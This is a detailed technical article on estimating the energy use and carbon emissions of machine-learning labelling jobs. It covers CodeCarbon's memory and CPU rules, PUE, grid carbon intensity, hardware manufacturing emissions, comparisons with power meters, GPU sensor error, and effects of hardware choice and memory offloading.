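Few computers can measure the power of their main memory, so CodeCarbon works it out from the amount installed. Version 2 assumed 3 watts for every 8 GB:

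memory power = 0.375 W × gigabytes of memory

The developers dropped this rule in version 3, released in April 2025, because memory power depends mainly on the number of modules and much less on their capacity. The current rule estimates the number of modules from total memory, assuming two for up to 16 GB, four for up to 64 GB and eight for up to 128 GB. For larger machines, it assumes large modules, up to 32 of them. On ordinary Intel and AMD machines, it allows 5 watts for each of the first four modules, 4.5 for each of the next four, 4 for each of the next eight and 3.5 for each one after that.

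CodeCarbon's current rule for memory power gives 10 watts for a laptop with 8 GB, up from 3 under the older rule, and 38 watts for a server with 1 TB, down from 384. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the older rule and reports tests run on a server with 2,000 GB of memory. The older rule gives 750 watts for that server, while the current one gives about 70 if it assumes 128 GB modules.

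The tracker adds these constant values for as long as the job runs, regardless of how much memory the model uses. With version 2 on a large server, the energy estimate for a small classifier could therefore depend more on the length of the run than on what the classifier does.

The versions can give very different totals for the same job. Suppose an LLM labels documents for one hour on a server with one GPU, 1 TB of memory and a CPU with a TDP of 350 watts running at 20% load. NVML reports an average GPU power of 500 watts, and the tracker cannot read RAPL.

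| | Older rules | Current rules, machine mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, from NVML | 500 Wh | 500 Wh |
| CPU, from TDP | 175 Wh | 38 Wh |
| Memory, from its size | 384 Wh | 38 Wh |
| Total | 1,059 Wh | 576 Wh |

The comparison between models changes too. If a small classifier does the same job in a hundredth of the time, with the GPU averaging 150 watts, CodeCarbon estimates that it uses 7.1 Wh under the older rules and 2.3 Wh under the current ones. The LLM would appear to use 149 times as much energy in the first case and about 255 times as much in the second. Both ratios are estimates, because they rely on estimated CPU and memory figures. A published comparison should therefore give the CodeCarbon version, and preferably the GPU, CPU and memory figures separately.

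### Adding up the run

The tracker takes a reading every 15 seconds and adds the energy used in each interval to a running total. The length of the interval matters little for components with counters. It matters more for the others, so a second routine samples them once a second. Very long intervals can cause errors even with a counter, because a counter returns to zero when it is full. On an AMD desktop that CodeCarbon's developers tested, the counter would fill in 234 seconds at 280 watts.

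Very short intervals cause a different error. The tracker calculates power by dividing energy by time, so if two readings are taken almost at the same moment, even a tiny amount of energy can come out as millions of watts. The energy total may still be reasonable. A small classifier can finish a test set in a second or two, so it is better to run it on many more documents, or on the same ones repeatedly, and divide the total energy by the number of documents processed.

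On a shared server, machine mode includes other users' electricity use in the labelling job's total. Process mode corrects this for the CPU and memory but not for the GPU, because the tracker measures the energy of the whole GPU. If two researchers run separate jobs on one GPU and each uses a tracker, both results include all of the GPU's electricity, so adding them counts it twice.

CodeCarbon's *API Reference* also lists functions that start and stop named tasks within a run and calculate each task's energy separately. Researchers who distil labels on their own hardware can therefore record the three figures needed for a break-even calculation: the energy used by the teacher's labelling, the student's training and the student's labelling of the collection.

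### Estimating from running time alone

CodeCarbon makes a dynamic estimate, which means that it samples power repeatedly during the run. A static estimate multiplies the running time by one assumed power:

energy = GPU-hours × assumed power per GPU × PUE

The ML Emissions Calculator is an online form that estimates emissions from the type of hardware, hours of use and location the user enters. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) tested both approaches against external measurements in hundreds of AI experiments.

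Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, provide a static estimate that is easy to follow. They wanted to know whether shortening a teacher's reasoning before training a student on it would save computing. Two large LLMs each answered about 283,000 questions correctly with written-out reasoning, two other models shortened the reasoning, and the researchers then trained students of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters in 55 separate runs. The work took 704.9 GPU-hours. Assuming 700 watts per GPU, a PUE of 1.15 and a grid that emits 79 grams of CO2e per kWh, the calculation is:

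704.9 GPU-hours × 700 W = 493.4 kWh

493.4 kWh × 1.15 = 567.4 kWh

567.4 kWh × 79 g = 44.8 kg CO2e

Anyone who knows or can predict a job's GPU-hours can make this estimate, even years afterwards or before the job begins. Its weakness is that it assumes GPUs run at their rated maximum power, which they rarely sustain. Vellaisamy and colleagues' H200 averaged 559 watts when it mostly processed prompts and 273 watts when answers were longer. The GPUs in *Compress-Distill* would have used 453 kWh at the higher average and 221 kWh at the lower one, which is less than half of the published figure.

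The static estimate is also the same for any two models that occupy a GPU for the same number of hours, even if one keeps the chip busy and the other leaves it waiting for memory. For a labelling job, a static estimate based on the GPU's rated power will usually be higher than the GPU's actual electricity use, most of all for small models run without batching.

### What the figure covers

An energy figure means little without its system boundary, the list of what it counts. CodeCarbon and the static estimate above draw the line in different places:

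| Source of energy use or emissions | CodeCarbon, default settings | Static estimate in *Compress-Distill* |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes, from NVML | Yes, at an assumed 700 W |
| CPU | Yes, from RAPL or an estimate | No |
| Memory | Yes, from an estimate | No |
| Disks, network, fans, power-supply losses | No | No |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | No | Yes, an extra 15% |
| Making the hardware | No | No |

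Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.15, the building needs another 0.15 kWh for every kilowatt-hour that the computers use. CodeCarbon's documentation gives a range of about 1.1 for efficient new data centres to 2.2 for old ones, and Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. If the *Compress-Distill* GPUs still draw 700 watts, a PUE of 1.1 would give 543 kWh and a PUE of 2.2 would give 1,086 kWh.

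CodeCarbon uses a PUE of 1.0 by default, which adds no data-centre overhead. If the user enters another value, the tracker applies it to the GPU, CPU and memory figures as well as to the total. Multiplying those figures by the PUE again counts the overhead twice, which is an easy mistake to make when reusing someone else's results file.

Multiplying by PUE does not account for all the electricity that the tracker misses. PUE counts a server's own fans and power supply losses as part of the computing equipment's consumption, so they are in the denominator of the ratio and the multiplier does not add them. This omitted power can be large. Kocher and colleagues used a power meter on an idle server with two Intel CPUs and four H100s, and 783 watts remained after they subtracted the power reported by RAPL and nvidia-smi.

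Eimler, Erle and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*, a paper on AI in education, suggest extending PUE to cover such losses. Their add-on for CodeCarbon multiplies the tool's result by a factor that depends on how busy the machine is, from 1.08 under heavy load to 1.60 below 10% load. This would attribute more of an ordinary computer's background consumption to small jobs. The factors are assumptions, and Eimler and colleagues think they may be too low for consumer hardware.

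### From electricity to emissions

To convert energy into emissions, CodeCarbon looks for a carbon intensity in the following order and uses the first one it finds:

1. a value that the user has entered;
2. a figure for the cloud provider's region, if the package has one;
3. a live figure from Electricity Maps, a company that tracks power grids, if the user has an access token;
4. a yearly figure for the state, province or electricity zone, in the United States, Canada, China, Sweden, Norway and Finland;
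5. a yearly figure for the country;
6. a world average of 475 grams.

The package has only one live source of its own for a single country, Great Britain, and the user has to switch it on.

The results file does not record which of these the tracker used. According to CodeCarbon, only Google among the three largest cloud companies publishes carbon intensities by region. For jobs on Amazon's AWS or Microsoft's Azure, the tracker therefore uses the machine's location, or the world average if it cannot determine the location. For a job run in Vermont, where the package's figure is 24 grams, the world average would overstate emissions by a factor of about 20.

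The yearly figures also differ in what they count. The country figures cover emissions over the whole life cycle of power generation, including building the power plants. The figures for US states come from the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 data and cover what the plants emit while running. The Chinese provincial figures cover carbon dioxide but no other greenhouse gases. A difference of a few tens of grams between a US state and a European country may therefore come from the definitions.

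Location can nevertheless change emissions enormously. This is the *Compress-Distill* job, with its energy held at 567.4 kWh, on four other grids:

| Grid | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 24 g/kWh | 13.6 kg |
| As published | 79 g/kWh | 44.8 kg |
| United States, average | 350 g/kWh | 199 kg |
| World, average | 475 g/kWh | 270 kg |
| West Virginia, mostly coal | 893 g/kWh | 507 kg |

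The job emits 37 times as much carbon in West Virginia as in Vermont for the same amount of electricity. Few choices about models make that much difference. Griot and colleagues found that shortening the reasoning sped up training by a factor of 2.0 to 7.6 but lowered the student models' accuracy. In Yang and Armour's tests, turning reasoning off saved a factor of 3.7 on average.

Replacing a large LLM with a small classifier can cut emissions more than moving to a cleaner grid. At the rates Zschache and Hartwig found, their linear classifier would cause about 0.6 grams of CO2e per 1,000 labels in West Virginia, while Llama 3.1 70B would cause 6.2 grams in Vermont.

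The state figures cover only the power plants inside each state, but electricity crosses state lines, so a data centre in Vermont runs partly on power from neighbouring states.

### Yearly, hourly and marginal figures

Solar power can supply much of a grid's electricity at noon and none at midnight, so a two-hour job may run at a carbon intensity well above or below the yearly average. Live data captures these changes. It also helps with planning, because bulk labelling can often wait a few hours until the grid's carbon intensity is lower.

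Average intensity, whether yearly or hourly, divides a grid's total emissions by all the electricity it generates. Marginal intensity instead describes the power plants that increase their output when demand rises. The two can be far apart. Suppose that a grid gets 90% of its power from nuclear plants and 10% from gas, and that gas plants meet any extra demand. CodeCarbon's documentation lists 29 grams per kWh for nuclear power and 743 for gas. The average is then:

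0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 743 ≈ 100 g/kWh

The marginal intensity is 743 grams per kilowatt-hour. On this grid, the *Compress-Distill* job would emit 57 kg using the average intensity and 422 kg using the marginal intensity.

Average intensity suits reporting, because everyone's shares add up to the grid's actual emissions. For deciding whether or when to run a job, marginal intensity is more suitable because it approximates how the job changes emissions. Marginal intensity is harder to estimate, since nobody can directly observe which power plant responded to one data centre's demand, and over several years extra demand may also lead companies to build new plants of a different kind. The documentation for Carbonara, another emissions tracker, describes using both rates. CodeCarbon's built-in tables contain averages, but users can enter a marginal figure instead.

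CodeCarbon uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, which is known as the location-based method. Companies also report emissions by the market-based method, which uses the intensity of the electricity they contract to buy and may be close to zero if they buy renewable energy. AWS gives its customers estimates by both methods, but they are not directly comparable with CodeCarbon's because they also include emissions from losses on power lines and from making AWS's hardware.

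### Emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions are those from producing a device rather than running it, though definitions vary. A blog post from SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, counts manufacturing and transport, and Carbonara also counts disposal. CodeCarbon leaves out all three.

A common way to share them among jobs comes from the Software Carbon Intensity standard, which Cloud Carbon Footprint, a tool for estimating emissions from cloud computing, uses:

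job's share = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

If Griot and colleagues had used servers with eight GPUs and a working life of five years (43,800 hours), their 704.9 GPU-hours would equal 88 hours of one whole server, about 0.2% of its life. The job's share would be about 2 kg for every tonne of CO2e emitted in making the server. That is 0.4% of the job's electricity emissions in West Virginia but 15% in Vermont, so leaving out manufacturing emissions matters most on the cleanest grids.

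The formula spreads embodied emissions over the server's expected lifespan, so the result also depends on how much work the server does in that time. If the server is idle half the time and only the hours in use count, each job's share doubles. The formula counts all the hardware a job reserves, so a small classifier that reserves a whole GPU is assigned the whole GPU's share even if it uses a fraction of the capacity. Running several small jobs on one GPU at once would reduce the embodied share of each.

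## How far software estimates lie from a power meter

A power meter between the wall socket and the computer records all the electricity the machine draws, including the fans, the circuit board and the losses in the power supply, none of which CodeCarbon counts. When researchers ran both at once, CodeCarbon's figure was usually lower, by a few per cent to about a third. They tested image models, chat and model training rather than bulk labelling, so their percentages are only a guide for a labelling job.

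### Fifty models on one workstation

Fischer tested static and dynamic estimates against a household energy meter on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The meter had no data connection, so a camera photographed its display at the start and end of each run, and a small program read the digits. The dynamic estimate came from CodeCarbon 3.0.1, which ran at the same time. For the static estimate, Fischer multiplied the running time by a fixed 300 watts for GPU runs and 125 watts for CPU-only runs.

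The 50 pre-trained models ranged from 2 million to 23 billion parameters. Thirty image classifiers sorted photographs for two minutes each, and 20 LLMs answered chat prompts for 15 minutes each. Because Fischer fixed the running time rather than the number of items, even the fastest classifier ran long enough to measure. Each result is an average of three runs.

CodeCarbon's estimates rose and fell with the meter's readings across models but were 20 to 30% too low, often by more than 100 watts. The static estimate was off by up to 40%, too high for the smallest models and too low for the largest, and was closest for mid-sized ones. The highest draw on the meter was 534 watts, for the LLM Magistral 24B.

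The 300 watts came from the ML Emissions Calculator, but NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. With 450 watts, the estimate for Magistral would have been only 16% too low, but the estimates for small models would have been much too high, so no single wattage would have fit both.

Fischer expects the gap between CodeCarbon and the meter to widen the longer a model runs. This is true in watt-hours, but the percentage error stays the same if both power figures stay steady, so it need not be larger for a ten-hour labelling job than for a ten-minute one.

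When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the CPU alone, the errors of both methods were more than ten times as large as on the GPU for nearly every model. In the most extreme case, CodeCarbon's error per 1,000 images was 5,225 joules on the CPU and 12 joules on the GPU. A CPU takes much longer and uses more energy to process the same images, so even the same percentage error would come to many more joules. Fischer does not give the CPU errors as percentages, so it is unclear whether CodeCarbon is proportionally less accurate on CPUs.

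### Why other tests found smaller gaps

Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*, found closer agreement on three machines with wattmeters. They trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits, which took about a minute, and a larger one to remove noise from images, which took one to two hours. This is CodeCarbon's estimate, in machine mode, as a percentage of the wattmeter reading:

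| Machine | One-minute run | Run of one to two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, one GPU | 85% | 88% |
| Server, three GPUs | 102% | 95% |
| Server, eight GPUs | 96% | 80% |

The one-minute results for the desktop and the three-GPU server deserve little weight, because their wattmeters recorded only one value during the whole run.

CodeCarbon's result for the longer run on the eight-GPU server looks better than it should because the tool overestimated memory power. The server had 512 GB of memory, and the rule in use at the time assigned it 192 watts. Over two hours, this accounted for 0.37 kWh of CodeCarbon's 1.69 kWh total, while the wattmeter showed 2.10 kWh. The current rule would assign the memory at most about 38 watts, which would lower CodeCarbon's total to about 1.4 kWh, or two-thirds of the wattmeter reading.

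In five shorter training runs on the same server, CodeCarbon also gave only 64 to 78% of the wattmeter reading. Its memory figures were very low. For one 26-minute run it gave 6 Wh, while the old rule for the whole machine gives 83 Wh, so Bouza Heguerte and colleagues probably ran it in process mode. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies*, a 2026 paper that relies on CodeCarbon, cites the 2023 study as having demonstrated the tool's accuracy. That overstates the finding, because much of the agreement on the largest machine came from two errors offsetting each other.

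The old memory rule hid even more missing power in a test by Kocher and colleagues. They connected a calibrated laboratory meter to a server with four H100s and 2,000 GB of memory, and trained image models on one of the GPUs. CodeCarbon's figure was 10.3% below the meter's. Eimler and colleagues cite this study for an underestimate of about 20%, but that figure does not appear in it.

The earlier rule assigned 750 watts to this server's memory, which drew about 12. The excess offset most of the 783 watts that the software left out at idle, a gap that grew to 941 watts under a stress test. With the current rule, CodeCarbon would leave out more than 700 watts on this server. By comparison, the GPU doing the training drew between 146 and 305 watts.

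Fischer used a version of CodeCarbon released after the rule changed, so an inflated memory figure did not offset the missing power. That probably explains much of the difference between Fischer's results and those from the large servers. The old rule explains little of the 88% on Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' desktop, where it added only 12 watts. CodeCarbon estimated the power of that desktop's AMD processor from its TDP, because at the time it could read RAPL only on Intel chips. The processor was about 4% busy, so an estimate based on half its TDP was probably too high and offset some of the missing power.

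A server's owner can measure the missing power directly. Most modern servers have a management controller, a built-in computer that reports the whole machine's power draw. It may update only once every five minutes, but that is enough for a steady load such as a long labelling job. Kocher and colleagues replaced CodeCarbon's memory assumption with a measured allowance for the missing power, which cut the error from 10.3% to 6.6%.

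### Total energy or energy above idle

The size of CodeCarbon's error also depends on the reference measurement. In *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning*, Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues (2024) trained four models, including BERT, on a desktop with an RTX 2080 Super GPU. They read a smart plug every two seconds and repeated each test five times. Their reference was only the energy above idle, which is the plug's total minus what the computer would have used doing nothing. CodeCarbon's estimates were close to that reference but below the plug's total. With no program running, CodeCarbon estimated 52 watts while the plug measured 66.

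The right measure is energy above idle if the computer would be on anyway, and total energy if someone switches it on just to label documents. CodeCarbon's default figure matches neither, because it includes the idle power of the chips and leaves out the fans and the power supply. The figure therefore came close to the energy above idle on this desktop partly by luck.

Total energy and energy above idle differed greatly on Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' eight-GPU server, which drew about 745 watts when idle. During a 16-minute training run, the wattmeter recorded 280 Wh, of which idle power accounted for 204 Wh and the training for only 76 Wh. CodeCarbon estimated 184 Wh, a third less than the total and 2.4 times the energy above idle.

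### The GPU's own power sensor

CodeCarbon's GPU figure can be no more accurate than the sensor on the card. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. They also measured the current flowing into the cards they had on their own bench.

NVIDIA states that the power sensor in its GPUs is accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found an error of about 5%, which is 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts. The most likely cause is differences between the resistors that the cards use to measure current, so the error varies from card to card but stays nearly the same on any one card. Two tests on the same GPU are therefore comparable, but if one test runs on a card that reads 5% high and the other on a card that reads 5% low, they will seem to differ by about 10% even if they use the same energy.

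On the A100 and H100, the sensor also misses three quarters of the run, because it averages the power over only 25 milliseconds in every 100. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The gaps cause less error in a long labelling job, since the recorded quarter usually resembles the rest, unless the program's power rises and falls in step with the sensor. In a test where the power cycled every 100 milliseconds, the measured energy varied by up to 30% from trial to trial. A small classifier that takes about 100 milliseconds per batch could show the same effect.

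For nine ordinary programs, including BERT, the energy calculated from a single run was wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. Yang and colleagues reduced the average to about 5% with this procedure:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
2. On cards whose sensors have gaps, insert eight short pauses, so that the sensor records different parts of the program.
3. Repeat the whole test four times, with random delays in between.
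4. Discard the readings from the moments when the reported power was still rising.

These errors apply to power readings, but CodeCarbon uses the GPU's running energy counter if there is one. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) presents such counters as a way to address the gaps in sampling. A counter probably cannot remove the fixed 5% error, because it presumably relies on the same resistors.

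Custom scripts can add further error. Kocher and colleagues tested a published program that called nvidia-smi ten times a second while it trained image models. Each pass through the training data took about 12 seconds and should have produced more than 100 readings, but in 39% of passes the program recorded ten or fewer. Its energy figures for single passes had a correlation of 0.64 with the meter's, compared with 0.99 when readings were taken directly from NVML. When measuring a labelling job with nvidia-smi, it is safer to count the readings before trusting the total.

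### Runs that end too soon

Zschache and Hartwig's linear classifier ran for 1.6 seconds. CodeCarbon's CPU estimate for a run that short depends on one or two samples of the load. On many recent GPUs, the power reading is also an average over the previous second, and much of that average reflects what the GPU was doing before the classifier started.

A longer run solves most of this. At the linear classifier's speed, five minutes would cover about 35,000 comments. If the same few documents go through the model repeatedly, the software must not reuse earlier answers. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external meter for computer components, reports that GPU researchers often lengthen their programs by several orders of magnitude for this reason. It warns that the longer program may be less realistic. This matters less for bulk labelling, which already repeats the same operation many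 times.

### Small classifiers on a CPU

CodeCarbon can overestimate or underestimate the energy use of a small classifier that runs on a CPU, depending mostly on whether other people are using the machine.

Suppose a classifier keeps 4 cores busy on a 64-core processor with a TDP of 350 watts, other users' jobs occupy the other 60 cores, and CodeCarbon cannot read RAPL. In machine mode, CodeCarbon assigns all 350 watts to the classifier. The classifier's share by cores is about 22 watts, so the CPU estimate is 16 times too high. Reading RAPL would not fix this, because RAPL also measures the whole processor. Process mode avoids most of the problem.

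If the classifier has the same machine to itself, machine mode gives about 35 watts for the CPU. A meter at the socket would also measure the fans, power supply and other parts, which can draw hundreds of watts on a large server, so CodeCarbon's figure is too low, as it was on Fischer's workstation.

CodeCarbon could not read RAPL on the computing clusters that Zschache and Hartwig used, so it estimated CPU power from TDP and load, and memory power with the old rule. They warn that the CPU figures may be too high. This would inflate the classifier's small total by a larger percentage than an LLM's, making the classifier's advantage look smaller than it is. Any power that CodeCarbon missed would make the advantage look larger.

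Their results allow a rough check on how much either error could matter. On H100 servers, by CodeCarbon's estimate, Llama 3.1 70B used about 400 times as much energy on the 189 comments as the linear classifier did, and was less accurate (48% against 57%). Suppose that each server drew another 800 watts that CodeCarbon missed, roughly what Kocher and colleagues found on a similar machine:

| | Linear classifier | Llama 3.1 70B |
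|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon estimate | 0.12 Wh | 48.6 Wh |
| Running time | 1.6 s | 161.6 s |
| Extra energy at 800 watts | 0.36 Wh | 35.9 Wh |
| Corrected total | 0.48 Wh | 84.5 Wh |
| Corrected energy per 1,000 labels | 2.5 Wh | 447 Wh |

The ratio of the LLM's energy use to the classifier's falls to about 180. If CodeCarbon had instead reported twice the classifier's actual energy use, and its figure for Llama were correct, the ratio would rise to about 800. The true ratio is uncertain by a factor of about four, but in both cases the classifier uses less than a hundredth of the LLM's energy.

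### Whether rankings survive the error

Fischer's range of 20 to 30% for CodeCarbon's underestimate is wide enough to distort comparisons between models. If the tool underestimates one model's energy use by 20% and another's by 30%, the ratio between them changes by about 14%, since 0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14. Researchers who rely on CodeCarbon often argue that comparisons still hold because it underestimates every model by a similar amount. Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026) cite Fischer's range in support of this argument in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*.

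The table shows what happens when model A's reading is 30% low and model B's is 20% low:

| True energy, A and B | True ratio | Readings, A and B | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 Wh and 100 Wh | 1.1 | 77 Wh and 80 Wh | 0.96 |
| 300 Wh and 100 Wh | 3 | 210 Wh and 80 Wh | 2.6 |
| 1,000 Wh and 1 Wh | 1,000 | 700 Wh and 0.8 Wh | 875 |

In the first row, the model that uses more energy appears to use less. In the last, the error makes no practical difference.

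The percentage of power that software misses can vary because some of the missing power is roughly constant. A hundred watts drawn by fans and other parts is 19% of the total for a model that brings the whole machine to 534 watts, and 40% for one that brings it to 250 watts. On a machine that runs nothing else, software therefore tends to underestimate energy by a larger percentage for small models that leave the GPU partly idle.

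Small differences can still be reliable if nearly everything else stays the same. Walser and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads page images, on one NVIDIA L4 GPU to extract fields from 500 registration forms. Their software read the GPU's power through NVML. At the best batch size, the 16-bit version used 11.22 milliwatt-hours (mWh) per page and the 8-bit version used 10.26, or 9% less. Results varied by no more than 0.02 mWh across three runs of each test. The power that NVML missed was probably similar for both versions, so the 8-bit version very likely did use less energy. Its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower.

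Comparisons between CPU and GPU programs are less reliable, as Walser and colleagues acknowledge. They also used CodeCarbon to measure three programs that convert PDFs into text for a model to read. On 500 contracts (about 3,000 pages), Tesseract, which runs on the CPU, used 4.3 mWh per page. Docling, which uses both the CPU and GPU, used 1.5 mWh per page, and the neural model DeepSeek-OCR 2 used 75 mWh.

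CodeCarbon modelled the CPU's power from its load, and its developers have seen such estimates range from 60% below RAPL to 190% above it. An overestimate of 190% is a factor of 2.9, as large as the gap between Tesseract and Docling. The error in comparing the two is probably smaller, since Docling also uses the CPU and would share part of it, but their order is uncertain. Errors of this size would not change DeepSeek-OCR 2's place in the ranking. Even if Tresseract's estimate were 60% too low, so that it used 2.5 times the estimated energy, DeepSeek-OCR 2 would still need about seven times as much per page.

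## Why the same labelling job gives different energy figures: hardware, memory offloading and running time

Two research groups can label the same documents with the same model, measure energy use without error, and still get figures several times apart, because some computers use more electricity for the same work. These real differences in consumption are easy to mistake for errors in the measuring software, since both change the reported watt-hours.

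Zschache and Hartwig tested the effect of hardware by running the same labelling job on three university clusters in Dresden and Leipzig, one with NVIDIA H100s and two with older or smaller NVIDIA cards, the V100 and the A30. The prompt and the serving software (vLLM) stayed the same. Each result is an average of ten runs. Each run labelled a different random half of 378 comments (189 comments), with the same ten halves for every model. They loaded each model before they started measuring.

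### Different graphics cards

This is the energy per 1,000 labels on each type of card, calculated from their CodeCarbon estimates. The accuracy figures come from the H100 runs.

| Model | Accuracy | A30 | V100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 15 Wh | 15 Wh | 31 Wh |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 15 Wh | 14 Wh | 30 Wh |
| Reasoning distillate of Llama 8B | 0.37 | 930 Wh | 730 Wh | 421 Wh |
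| Reasoning distillate of Qwen 14B | 0.39 | 1,344 Wh | 1,221 Wh | 834 Wh |

The H100 used about twice as much energy as the other cards for the ordinary models, which answered with only a category name, but the least energy for the reasoning models. Zschache and Hartwig conclude that an H100 becomes efficient only when the model writes a substantial amount of text.

The previous explanation is probably incomplete, because the H100 was also slower on the short answers. Llama 3.1 8B took 37 seconds on the H100 and 21 seconds on the A30, although the H100 has faster memory and does more arithmetic per second. Something outside the GPU, such as the software that passes each text to the model, may have limited the speed. A large GPU also draws more power than a small one while it waits.

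CodeCarbon's totals include estimates for the CPU and memory, which makes it harder to compare the GPUs. An A30 cannot draw more than 165 watts, so one card can use at most 0.95 Wh in 21 seconds. CodeCarbon estimated 2.91 Wh for the run, so at least two-thirds of that was for the rest of the machine. The H100 still used more energy than the A30 when only the GPUs are counted. Its run came to 5.86 Wh, and the GPU's share was larger than the CPU's or the memory's, so the H100 alone used at least 1.95 Wh.

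The energy gap between models also depended on the card. The reasoning distillate of Llama 8B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary model on the H100, 48 times as much on the V100 and 60 times as much on the A30. The distillate used more energy on every card, but applying the H100 ratio to the A30 would have underestimated the gap there by a factor of about four.

Yang and Armour found a clearer advantage for newer hardware when they kept the GPUs full of work and the models mostly wrote long answers. They ran the same models on four platforms, with the RTX PRO 6000, a recent workstation card, as the baseline. A pair of older RTX A6000 cards used 1.9 to 2.2 times as much energy as the baseline. The GH200, a server chip that combines a CPU and a GPU, used 0.61 to 0.77 times as much, and the GB10, the chip in NVIDIA's small DGX Spark desktop computer, 0.53 to 0.62 times. The energy ranking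 of the models was almost identical across platforms (rank correlation 0.99).

The GB10's energy saving depended on which components were counted. An ordinary graphics card's reading includes the card's own memory, but the GB10's GPU reading does not, because its CPU and GPU share the computer's memory. When Yang and Armour counted the energy of the whole chip package instead, the GB10 used 1.03 times as much as the RTX PRO 6000, so its saving disappeared. The GH200 kept most of its saving, with its ratio to the RTX PRO 6000 rising from 0.64 to 0.73.

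The serving software can affect the energy figure as much as the GPU does. In *Bench360* (2025), Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four serving programs on three mid-range GPUs. On an A30 with 128 requests in a batch, vLLM produced 964 tokens a second and Hugging Face's TGI 263. On each GPU, vLLM used the least energy per token on average across all their tests, even though it did not always keep the GPU busiest.

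### More GPUs and more machines

Adding GPUs shortens a labelling job but doesn't necessarily reduce its energy use. Zschache and Hartwig ran most of their LLMs on one, two and four H100s, and adding cards always cut the running time but never reduced the energy use, which sometimes rose. The reasoning distillate of Qwen 32B took 2,256 seconds and used 374 Wh on one H100. Another run took 807 seconds and used 379 Wh, apparently on four cards, since the average power was about 1,690 watts.

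Splitting a model between two servers was much worse than keeping it in one. Zschache and Hartwig gave large models two H100s in both cases, either in the same server or in two servers connected by a network:

| Model | One server | Two servers | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 162 s, 48.6 Wh | 305 s, 94.9 Wh | 1.95 times |
| Jamba Mini 1.5 | 79 s, 17.4 Wh | 114 s, 29.8 Wh | 1.71 times |
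| Reasoning distillate of Llama 70B | 2,543 s, 702 Wh | 6,793 s, 1,900 Wh | 2.71 times |

With two servers, the software put the first half of the model's layers on one and the second half on the other. Each GPU was therefore idle while the other worked, and both were idle while data crossed the network. Average power for Llama 3.1 70B was 1,083 watts on one server and 1,121 on two, so almost all the extra energy came from the longer running time.

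A faster connection and fuller batches reduce this extra energy use. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) compared two DGX Sparks linked by cable with a single one. With the model's layers divided between the two machines and one request sent at a time, the pair used a median of 1.51 times as much GPU energy per token as the single machine. With 64 requests at once, it used 1.19 times as much. The single machine used less energy per token in all 156 comparisons with the same number of simultaneous requests.

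If a model fits on one GPU, the better way to finish sooner is to run a copy on each GPU and divide the documents among the copies. Each label is independent of the others, so the copies don't need to communicate, and the running time falls while the energy per label stays about the same.

### When the model does not fit in the GPU's memory

A large model may need more memory than the GPU has. Memory offloading makes it possible to run such a model anyway, by keeping part of it in the computer's main memory. This is what happens with a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 with 80 GB:

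1. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model takes up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.
2. The GPU also needs space for the KV cache and its working data. If that leaves 70 GB for parameters, the other 70 GB has to stay in main memory.
3. The model works through its layers in order. Whenever it reaches a layer that is not on the GPU, the software copies that layer across the link from main memory, and later overwrites it with another.
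4. Every pass through the model uses every layer, so the software copies the same 70 GB again on each pass. Prefill takes one pass and produces the first token of the answer. Each further token takes another pass.

The speed of the link determines the delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that a GPU read from main memory at 25.3 GB per second. At that speed:

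70 GB ÷ 25.3 GB/s ≈ 2.8 seconds per pass

The H100's own memory, at 3,350 GB per second, would supply the same 70 GB in about 0.02 seconds. With offloading, a three-token label needs three passes, or 8.3 seconds of copying. An H100 draws about 120 watts while it waits, so waiting alone would use about 1,000 joules per label, or 277 Wh per 1,000 labels.

Batching greatly reduces copying time, because the GPU uses each copied layer for every document in the batch. Copying alone would take 96 days for a million documents processed one at a time. With 64 documents per batch, it would take 36 hours, and the energy the GPU uses while waiting would fall to about 4 Wh per 1,000 labels.

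Yang and Armour measured the effect of offloading on a GH200 with 96 GB of GPU memory. They ran two mixture-of-experts models without reasoning, one with 57% of its parameters in main memory and the other with 91%. Compared with the trend across seven models that fitted entirely on the GPU, the offloaded models produced tokens at 0.04 to 0.22 times the speed and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token, while accuracy hardly changed. They drew 200 to 250 watts, compared with 290 to 700 watts for the models that fitted, so energy rose less than running time.

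The GH200 is a favourable case for offloading because its CPU and GPU share an unusually fast link. Yang and Armour estimate that 180 to 330 GB of parameters crossed it every second. The penalty would probably be larger on an ordinary server with a link of 25 GB per second.

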